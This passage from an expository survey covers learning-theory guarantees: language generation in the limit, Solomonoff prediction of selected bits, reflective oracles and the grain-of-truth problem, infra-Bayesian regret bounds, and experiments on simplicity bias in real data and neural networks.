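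A program can do this if it can check whether a given sentence belongs to a given candidate. It compares candidates on longer and longer finite lists of sentences.

The guarantee normally has no deadline, and the learner never knows whether it has made its last mistake. If the list of candidates is finite, a fixed number of distinct examples is always enough. Naming the language has no such bound even with two candidates, "all strings" and "all strings of even length", because the adversary can show any number of even-length strings before it shows an odd-length one.

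For infinite lists, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, found an intermediate guarantee, in which the number of examples needed can depend on the true language but not on the order in which the adversary presents the examples. This too is possible for every countable class, but no algorithm can achieve it only by checking whether sentences belong to candidate languages, even if there are only two candidate languages.

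### How much of the language a learner can cover

The algorithm avoids errors by restricting itself to smaller and smaller parts of the language. Suppose the language is the even numbers and the adversary has shown 2, 4 and 8. If the last critical candidate is "2 and the multiples of 4", the algorithm produces 12, which is valid. When 6 appears, the algorithm discards this candidate but may move to another just as narrow. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, where a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. The opposite error, generating from a candidate that is too large, resembles hallucination. Charikar and Pabbaraju proved that for some classes no learner can both avoid these errors and eventually cover the whole language.

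Partial coverage is possible. Put the sentences of the true language in a fixed order. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) gives the usual measure, lower density, as

lim inf (as n → ∞) of (number of the first n sentences that the learner ever produces) / n.

The original algorithm's lower density can be zero. According to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei found an algorithm in 2025 that guarantees a lower density of at least 1/8 for every countable class. They later raised this to 1/2, which is the best possible because an adversary that always shows the first sentence on the list that nobody has yet mentioned will be the first to mention at least half the sentences in every initial stretch of the list.

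A learner might cover half of the list on average but still skip 1,000 sentences in a row at one point and a million much later. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei proved that for some countable classes, every learner that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily long stretches of the language almost uncovered.

A stricter measure, lower Banach density, requires good coverage in every long enough stretch. In November 2026, Kleinberg and Wei, in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, determined the best value a learner can achieve for each language in a countable class. But they constructed classes in which no learner achieves the best value for every language, because achieving it for one language means covering another less well.

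## Environments that no hypothesis of the agent fully describes

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's task, the true language is always on the learner's list of candidates. Many of the earlier guarantees need a similar assumption, called realizability, that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. This assumption fails for a stream of bits in which every even bit copies the bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11, and the odd bits come from something the agent can't model, such as an opponent who studies its predictions. None of the agent's hypotheses then describes the whole stream, although the even bits are perfectly predictable. If a fair coin set the odd bits, realizability could still hold, because a short program can describe a source that tosses a coin and repeats each result.

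A guarantee proved for a class of environments can fail completely outside that class. Suppose an agent has two levers, one of which always gives 1 less reward than the other, and it sees a bit after each pull. Under all its hypotheses, the bits are independent, with fixed probabilities for each lever. The agent pulls the worse lever as long as the bits run 010101…, then switches permanently to the better one when the pattern breaks. If any of the hypotheses is true, the pattern soon breaks and the agent loses less than 3 in total on average, so its regret per step goes to zero. But if the bits follow the pattern forever, the agent never switches and loses 1 at every step.

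### What Solomonoff's mixture learns about the even bits

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) asked in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* whether Solomonoff's mixture learns to predict the even bits of a sequence. They were motivated by classification, where a simple rule may link images of characters to their labels even if no simple program produces the images.

Dominance alone doesn't guarantee that the mixture predicts the even bits well. One hypothesis in the mixture treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses and each even bit as a copy of the odd bit before it. It gives the first 2n bits a probability of 2^(−n), so the mixture's log loss on them is at most n bits plus a constant. But this bound applies to the total loss on odd and even bits. If the mixture loses only 0.9n bits on the odd positions, it can still lose 0.1n bits on the even ones.

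Lattimore and colleagues proved that the mixture does learn the even bits, provided we rescale its probabilities for 0 and 1 to add up to one. More generally, take any program that, for every history, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If its predictions are always right on the stream, the mixture's probability for the right bit approaches 1 at the positions it predicts, whatever happens elsewhere. The proof runs roughly as follows:

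1. Take the programs whose output eventually breaks the rule, and cut off each one's output at its first wrong bit. Each then prints one finite string and stops.
2. All the programs that print exactly the string x and stop have a total weight of about 2^(−K(x)). The mixture's weight on the history followed by a wrong bit is therefore no more than about this size. Flipping the last bit of a string barely changes its complexity, so the same limit holds with the right bit in place of the wrong one.
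3. M(x) also counts programs that print x and then continue. As x grows, 2^(−K(x)) becomes negligible compared with M(x), so the wrong bit's share of the probability goes to zero.

Step 3 uses a result that four mathematicians had shared only privately. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version and give a separate proof that also bounds the errors. Here an error is the probability that the mixture gives to the wrong bit. The errors on the even bits go to zero, but their sum can be infinite, as with the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …. The sum of their squares is always finite, and so is the sum for any other power above 1. The bound grows exponentially with the length of the rule's program for general rules, but only polynomially for classifiers that run within a fixed time limit.

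Suppose every even bit is 0 and someone chooses the odd bits so that the errors of a forecaster who uses the mixture have an infinite sum. The forecaster still becomes almost sure, at every step, that the next even bit will be 0. Yet the product of these probabilities over all future steps is zero, so the forecaster is also sure that the pattern will break some day. Bauwens and Kuznetsov add that no computable source produces such a stream with positive probability.

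Without rescaling, the mixture can fail to converge. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence of odd-position bits for which the mixture assigns, at infinitely many even positions, a substantial probability to the stream ending there. It still gives the right bit a far higher probability than the wrong one, so guesses based on it remain good. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the rescaled mixture also learns rules that involve chance, such as "each even bit copies the one before it 80% of the time".

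### Equals outside each other's hypotheses

Realizability usually fails once an environment contains other learners. Suppose two players repeatedly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Each player assumes that the other is tossing a coin with a fixed, unknown bias, and adjusts their own play to the other's past choices. Because both players adjust, both assumptions are false.

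Larger classes have the same problem. A player who can learn to predict every computable opponent is not computable, because Putnam's construction turns any computable predictor into an opponent it never predicts correctly. If two such players meet, neither is among the other's hypotheses. Access to an oracle, such as one that reveals which programs halt, doesn't help. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that the best predictor for all programs that use a given deterministic oracle always needs a stronger oracle.

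In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players learn to predict one another if their priors give some weight to the truth, a condition called a "grain of truth". *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the grain-of-truth problem as finding a general and natural class of strategies that contains its own learner, meaning a strategy that achieves low regret against every member of the class.

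### Oracles that may toss coins

One response is to enlarge the class until it contains its own learners. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano defined a reflective oracle, which answers questions of the form "Given this history, does program T output 1 with probability above p?" T may consult the same oracle. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability equals p.

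This freedom removes the contradiction in Putnam's construction. Suppose program D queries the oracle on whether D itself outputs 1 with probability above ½, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above ½, the oracle would return yes and D would never print 1. If it were below ½, the oracle would return no and D would always print 1. The probability must therefore be exactly ½. The oracle then answers with a fair coin toss, and D prints 1 half the time.

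If a program might run forever without an answer, the oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 and 1 in some consistent way. Every program that uses the oracle therefore defines probabilities that sum to 1. A mixture that dominates all of these programs is the best predictor for the class and also belongs to it.

In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used such oracles to construct a class that contains every computable policy and the policies that maximize expected reward under priors over the class. Two such agents can each have the other among their hypotheses. Even if they predict each other correctly, they may play badly because they never test better actions. But the researchers proved that agents that use Thompson sampling converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by changing its policy alone.

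Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can make guesses at their answers that eventually settle, though nobody can tell when. Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor developed this version further in 2025. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an agent built on such an oracle is easier to approximate than AIXI is known to be. In their view, its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

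Leike and his co-authors called their result a formal solution to the grain-of-truth problem, but Kosoy and Pathak consider the problem still open. They ask for a natural class, and whether Leike's class qualifies is debatable, since all the agents must share one oracle that no physical machine can fully implement.

The larger class also gives a better guarantee for the even bits. Kusum compares the mixture with a hypothesis that follows the copying rule at even positions and uses the mixture's own predictions at odd ones. This hypothesis belongs to the class, because programs with the oracle can calculate the mixture's predictions. By dominance, the mixture's log loss is at most K + c bits higher, where K is the length of the rule and c is a constant. At odd positions the two have the same loss, whatever the bits are. At even positions the comparison hypothesis loses nothing. Therefore

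log loss of the mixture on the even bits ≤ K + c.

If K + c is 100, the mixture's errors on the even bits have the same limits as if a 100-bit program produced the whole stream.

Kusum extends this to rules that only limit a probability, such as "if the pressure falls, the chance of rain is between 60% and 80%". With the same 100 bits, the expected number of predictions that miss the allowed range by more than 0.1 is at most 3,466, which is also Solomonoff's limit for a source that a 100-bit hypothesis fully describes. The theorem also covers the rule that copies 80% of the time, but only for the reflective mixture.

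### A universal predictor inside its own environment

AIXI predicts its inputs but treats its actions as free choices made outside the environment. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole record of actions and inputs. Joint AIXI is not computable, so its actions may not come from any source in its mixture. In that case, its actions resemble the odd bits and its inputs the even bits.

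In one environment, each input is the agent's last action. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the total probability that the unrescaled joint mixture gives to these inputs falls to zero. AIXI's own mixture always keeps this probability above some fixed positive number. After rescaling, the joint mixture learns to predict every deterministic computable environment that keeps producing inputs, whatever actions the agent takes.

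In these theorems, an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI might never choose the harmful series of actions itself, so no one has proven that it fails in practice. The positive result covers predictions only for the actions taken, so it doesn't show that the agent acts well either. Whether joint AIXI learns random environments remains open.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles to place an agent's own policy among its hypotheses. The agent has beliefs about "universes", each of which describes both the agent and its environment, so its own choices count as evidence about similar agents. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two identical agents defect if each treats the other's choice as independent of its own, but cooperate if each expects the other to choose as it does, because each is then in effect choosing between 0.6 for mutual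 cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection.

The main theorem is that agents with a grain of truth converge to behaviour in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its beliefs, including its beliefs about how the agents resemble each other. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions that no agent takes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee high rewards.

### Hypotheses that leave some things open

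The other response keeps the class small and lets each hypothesis describe only part of the environment. For example, the laws of physics limit how fast a car can accelerate but don't determine what the driver will do. An agent could learn these limits without a theory of drivers. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this approach, which they call infra-Bayesianism.

In the framework of Appel and Kosoy (2025), *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a hypothesis M assigns to each action a a set M(a) of probability distributions over outcomes. The set is convex, so it also contains every weighted average of its members. M is true if, after every history, the real distribution lies in the set for the chosen action. An adversary may pick any distribution from the set and may react to the past. The value of M is the best expected reward per round that an action guarantees in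 the worst case:

V(M) = max over a of (min over μ in M(a) of the expected reward).

Over T rounds, the agent's regret under M is

T × V(M) − the agent's expected total reward,

in the worst environment that M allows. The agent competes with someone who knows M but not which distributions the adversary will pick.

To apply this to the even bits, suppose each round is one pair of bits. Before the pair appears, the agent picks a rule for guessing the second bit: "copy the first", "flip the first", "always 0" or "always 1". It earns 1 if the guess is right. The copying hypothesis allows every distribution over the pairs 00 and 11. In the worst case, "copy" earns 1 and every other rule earns 0, so the hypothesis has value 1 and the agent's regret is the expected number of even bits it gets wrong.

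Suppose the list also includes the flipping hypothesis, which allows only 01 and 10, and a hypothesis that allows all four pairs. An agent can start with "copy" and switch permanently to "flip" after its first error. If copying or flipping is the true rule, the agent makes at most one error, however the odd bits are chosen. Under the third hypothesis, every policy earns 0 in the worst case, so none has positive regret.

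Exponential weights over the four rules would also work here, because the agent's guesses don't affect the stream. If actions have delayed effects, the best policy in hindsight can be too strong a benchmark. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of decision problems where regret against it must grow exponentially with episode length. This result does not apply to their own measure of regret.

Their general algorithm works like a betting market:

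1. Treat each hypothesis as a bettor that bets against the agent's current probabilities.
2. Set the probabilities so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor profits on average whenever the agent's probabilities are outside its set. No bettor can gain more than all the wealth, so these errors must become rare or small.
3. Choose actions that either earn nearly as much as the remaining hypotheses guarantee or help to tell those hypotheses apart.

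Another bettor profits whenever the agent overestimates its rewards. With 1,000 hypotheses, there is a 99% probability that the total squared distance between the agent's probabilities and the true hypothesis's sets is at most about 12.2, however many rounds there are.

Appel and Kosoy apply the method to Markov decision processes in which each state and action has a set of possible distributions over what happens next. With S states, A actions and T episodes of h steps each, they achieve a regret of at most

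h × √(S³ × A × T),

up to constants and logarithmic factors, if the reward that can be guaranteed per episode is at most 1. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With 20 states, 4 actions and ten-step episodes, the formula gives 0.18 per episode after 100 million episodes and 0.018 after ten billion. For robust linear bandits, where linear equations define the sets, regret also grows as √T. Appel and Kosoy reduced its dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space from quadratic to linear.

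Neither algorithm is computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of about √T for a special case of robust linear bandits. In this case, the actions and outcomes are points in balls, and each hypothesis constrains the average outcome. They also proved that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard.

### Is the worst case too little to ask for?

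Low regret in this sense can permit foolish behaviour when events go better than the worst case. Suppose the agent also earns 1 for each odd bit it guesses correctly, and the source of those bits may react to the guess. The copying hypothesis still guarantees only 1 per pair. If the source doesn't react and the agent gets 500 of 1,000 odd bits right, it can miss 500 even bits on purpose and still have zero regret under the copying hypothesis, even though it has had ample opportunity to learn the rule.

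Supporters can reply that regret must be low for every true hypothesis on the list. If the list includes the true hypothesis "even bits copy, and at least 40 of every 100 guesses at odd bits are right", the agent must earn about 1.4 per pair. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the stream may be favourable in a way that no hypothesis on the list describes. For example, lucky and unlucky runs might grow longer and longer, so that no such minimum holds for any fixed number of guesses.

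Another reply is that natural learning algorithms wouldn't behave this way. An algorithm that follows the best policy for some plausible hypothesis would miss an even bit only if a plausible hypothesis made missing it worthwhile. But a regret bound doesn't guarantee that an agent uses such an algorithm. A stricter criterion is also hard to formulate, because two true hypotheses can have different optimal policies.

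*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) proposes a stricter standard for pure prediction. At each step the learner names a set of labels, which must include the label that occurs and exclude any label that the true hypothesis rules out. In the even-bit stream, the learner should answer "0 or 1" at odd positions and name only the copied bit at even ones. The learner can't make up for mistakes at even positions with lucky guesses at odd ones.

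Under this standard, a learner may have to make many more mistakes, because nobody tells it when its set was too large. With n ordinary hypotheses, one of them true, a learner can limit itself to log₂ n mistakes. With n partial hypotheses, the limit is n − 1, and some classes force a deterministic learner to make that many. For 1,000 hypotheses, the limit is 999 mistakes instead of 9. For infinite classes, Kosoy proves that the best possible number of mistakes over N steps is either bounded, proportional to √N up to logarithmic factors, or proportional to N.

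Partial hypotheses do not solve the problem of irreversible mistakes. The two-door environments L and R are also hypotheses in this framework, each a set containing a single distribution, and no policy has low regret in both.

The guarantee can also be weak against other agents. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a hypothesis that leaves the opponent's behaviour entirely open guarantees only 0.2 per round, which the agent can get by always defecting. The hypothesis "this opponent cooperates whenever I cooperated in the previous round" raises the guarantee to about 0.6 in a long game, but it helps only if it is true and is one of the agent's hypotheses.

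## What real data and trained networks show about the environments that occur

Most of the guarantees described so far assume something about the environment that no theorem can prove, so researchers have looked for evidence in real data and in the neural networks that learn from it. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue that real data sets are far simpler than random ones and that neural networks favour simple data too. They think this match explains why similar networks can learn so many different things despite the no-free-lunch theorems.

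### Compressing real data

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, but the size of a compressed file plus the length of the program that unpacks it gives an upper limit on the complexity of the original data. Goldblum and colleagues used the ordinary compression program bzip2 to shrink a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 MB and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 GB. If all data sets of the same size were equally likely, the chance of compressing the reviews this far would be less than 1 in 10^1,292,913,987.

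Some of the savings could come from files using more bits per character than they need. To check this, the researchers shuffled the data before compressing them. The shuffled reviews compressed to 836.7 MB and the shuffled speech to 9.69 GB, so the order of the data accounts for a large part of the savings on the reviews and a smaller part on the speech.

These results rule out a uniform source, but they don't show that a short program could produce the data. The compressed reviews still take up about 3.1 billion bits, and Solomonoff's limit for a program of that length would be about 3.1 billion errors. The data's true complexity may be much lower, because bzip2 detects only a few kinds of pattern.

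For classification, the labels need to be simple once the inputs are known. A trained network provides a way to measure this. If the network gives the true label of an example a probability of p, a standard coding method can store that label in about log₂(1/p) bits. The complexity of the labels, given the inputs, is therefore at most about

length of the compressed network + sum of log₂(1/p) over all examples.

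If a 100,000-bit network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct value of each of a million yes-or-no labels, the network and the labels encoded with it take about 252,000 bits in total, instead of a million. Goldblum and colleagues greatly compressed the labels in most of the spreadsheet-like data sets they tried and in two standard collections of labelled photographs. They also proved that if the labels are random, then with high probability no network much shorter than the list of labels can fit them appreciably better than guessing.

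### Image networks on data without images

Convolutional networks are designed for images and detect the same local patterns everywhere in a picture. Goldblum and colleagues instead trained them on tables of data, for tasks such as predicting airline delays or clicks on a web page. They turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature. Neighbouring pixels had no special relationship, so the design's main assumption was false, but the networks still predicted the labels well.

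A theorem explains most of this success. If the examples are independent draws from one source, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of examples and K is essentially the length of the compressed network in bits. With a million examples and a K of 10,000, the last term is about 0.06 for δ = 1%. In the experiments, these limits came close to the errors that the researchers measured. But the theorem does not predict that a short network will fit the training labels. That was a finding about these particular data sets.

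The researchers also combined a small image network with a much larger one, and penalized the combination for relying on the larger network. It correctly classified 93.9% of images in the small CIFAR-10 collection and 81.1% in the much larger ImageNet, matching the better of the two networks on each. On CIFAR-100, it scored 72.0%, while the small network alone scored 75.2%.

### Simple and complex sequences in language models

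Goldblum and colleagues also tested how much probability language models assign to different number sequences. They generated sequences from short formulas that use addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of its shortest formula. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, assigned exponentially less probability to sequences as their complexity rose, much as Solomonoff's prior would. The largest version of GPT-3 assigned more probability to simple sequences than much smaller versions did.

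GPT-3's training on huge amounts of text could explain this result. The researchers therefore also generated binary sequences with GPT-2, an older model, both before and after training. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 0000… has complexity 1 and 0101… has complexity 2. Untrained networks with random parameters produced simple ten-symbol sequences exponentially more often than complex ones. For 100-symbol sequences, the averages over 100,000 samples were as follows.

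| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniform random choice | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, base | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, large | 46.34 |

The untrained networks' average is only about 0.36 below the uniform average. With this many samples, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the trained models' preference for simple sequences comes from their training.

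However, a strong bias toward simple sequences can leave the average complexity almost unchanged. If a network produced 0000… once in a thousand attempts, it would do so about 10^27 times as often as uniform choice would, yet this would lower the average by only 0.1. Complex sequences are so numerous that a bias has to be enormous before simple ones make up a noticeable share.

### How strong the bias has to be

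In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in a small system. They studied functions that assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the 128 strings of seven bits. They randomly set the parameters of a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity by applying a standard compression method to its list of 128 outputs.

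Changing how widely the random parameters varied changed the network's bias. With a spread of 1, the probability of a function with complexity K was roughly proportional to 2^(−K). The number of such functions grows as 2^K, which cancels this effect, so simple functions as a group appeared about as often as complex ones. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but nearly all the functions that appeared were complex.

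Even a slightly weaker bias can therefore make a large difference. If each function's probability were proportional to 2^(−0.8K), functions with a complexity of 100 would have about 65,000 times as much total probability as functions with a complexity of 20.

The researchers then trained both versions on 64 of the inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training data, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance. The network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than the other on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. Mingard and colleagues predicted about how complex the learned functions would be from the untrained network's bias and the data, which suggests that much of the useful bias was there before training.

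A wider spread also led to more errors with 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,000 small photographs. When the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the digits' labels, the advantage of the stronger bias shrank. These experiments are more convincing than a correlation between simplicity and success, because the researchers varied the bias while keeping the network's design and training method the same.

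### Training on the output of random programs

Training a network to minimize log loss on data from many sources pushes it towards a Bayesian mixture of those sources. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used this to approximate Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained several kinds of network to predict the outputs.

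On 6,000 test sequences, every kind of network had a lower loss than a limit based on the lengths of the programs that generated the data, although the networks were never given those programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe this limit as rather loose. On 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, transformers (the design behind most language models) did only slightly better than guessing. The researchers note that random programs aren't necessarily likely to generate the tasks people care about.

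Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, trained transformers on random characters that had passed through neural networks with random weights. Without further training, the models did better than chance on all six test sets, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Bloem argues that this doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the pre-training method assumes that data come from computation combined with randomness.

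In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a second network, the generator, to write the programs. The generator earns a reward if learning from a program's output would change the first network in line with that network's recent progress. Random noise and patterns the first network has already mastered earn little reward.

The researchers tested the first network on text, images, audio, music, DNA, code and formal proofs, without training it on any of them. Its loss on each kind of data closely followed

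loss = E + A × C^(−b),

where C is the amount of computation and E is a floor that more computation can't lower. For web text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removed about a quarter of the remaining gap to the floor. Published values of b for networks trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. For C code, the network's value was 0.116 and the published one is 0.17. A similar b doesn't mean a similar loss, because a network that has never seen real data lacks facts about the world, which should leave it with a higher floor.

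The training can also reduce the amount of data needed for later learning. A network that had this training first needed 320 million tokens of audio data to finish learning, compared with 496 million for one that started from scratch. These figures don't include the computation spent on the initial training.

Cowsik and colleagues also trained networks on programs drawn from a fixed universal prior in the same language, and these improved much more slowly. Among 164 million programs from this prior, 1,526 printed arithmetic sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but none printed Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences. The generator had produced examples of all of these by the 512th round of training. Networks trained on artificial grammars did better than the self-taught ones on text and code, but worse on images, music and audio.

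The results therefore suggest that very different kinds of real data share patterns that a computer can generate by itself. They don't show that a program's length in this language is a good guide to how often its patterns occur. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters. The researchers also chose the training settings using results on web text and DNA, so the experiment was not completely independent of real data.

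### Good averages and rare environments

Li and Teng (2026) show in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a trained network, which only approximates the ideal mixture, can lose much of the mixture's guarantee. If a predictor's log loss, averaged over environments according to their prior probability, is at most η bits higher than the mixture's, then its extra squared error, averaged the same way, is at most a constant times η. But in a single environment with prior probability w, the extra error can be proportional to η/w if the predictor fails after an opening sequence that is rare under the mixture but certain in that environment.

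For example, if η is 0.01 and w is one in a million, η/w is 10,000, whereas the ideal mixture's total squared error is at most about 14. A predictor can therefore do well on average on common tests and still do very poorly in a rare environment. Li and Teng also prove that the average-case guarantee weakens only gradually if the mix of environments changes. If no environment becomes more than C times as common as in training, the extra error, averaged over the new mix, is at most proportional to log C + Cη.

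### What past success can establish

Mingard and colleagues conclude from the success of neural networks in science that the networks' bias must reflect "something deep about the structure of the natural world". Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute the experimental findings of Goldblum and colleagues, but they object that any argument from past success is itself induction and therefore subject to their own no-free-lunch theorem for series of problems. The compressed reviews, like Goodman's green emeralds, also fit the hypothesis that the pattern will end tomorrow.

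Ebtekar and colleagues also consider how much the data's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. For large data sets that already exist, the choice of language makes little difference. If the reviews took at least 836.7 MB in some other language, an interpreter written in that language for the one where they take 393.2 MB would need more than 440 MB. But the choice matters for predicting the next observation, because changing the language by a few bits can change which continuation is simplest.

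These data sets are also a selected sample, because people mostly collect data in which they expect to find patterns. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their observations may not hold for all data sets. The experiments also tested only prediction, so they provide no evidence about how often an agent will meet traps or opponents.

The experiments are reasonable evidence that future data will have similar patterns, but only for someone who already accepts induction.

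It is much easier to support the claim that networks are biased towards simple functions than the claim that the world is simple. Mingard and colleagues counted the functions that random parameters produce, and they needed no assumption about nature because they chose the parameter distribution themselves. "Simple" still depends on a measure of complexity, but researchers can state the measure and check whether others give similar results.

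Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the experiments with random programs are also evidence of a bias in the learner. A network that fits all its training data could still give any answer on new inputs, even if the data came from a universal prior. So if it does well on new inputs, its design or training method must also favour some answers over others. They recommend studying this bias in untrained networks.

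Knowing a learner's bias is useful even where the bias is wrong. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a problem that researchers have long struggled to solve probably relies on a superficial feature of the training data. Suppose every training photo of a cow shows grass. Detecting a green background may then be a simpler rule than detecting the cow's shape, and it will also work on test photos from the same collection. Someone who knows that the network favours simple functions can predict that it may fail to recognize a cow on a beach.
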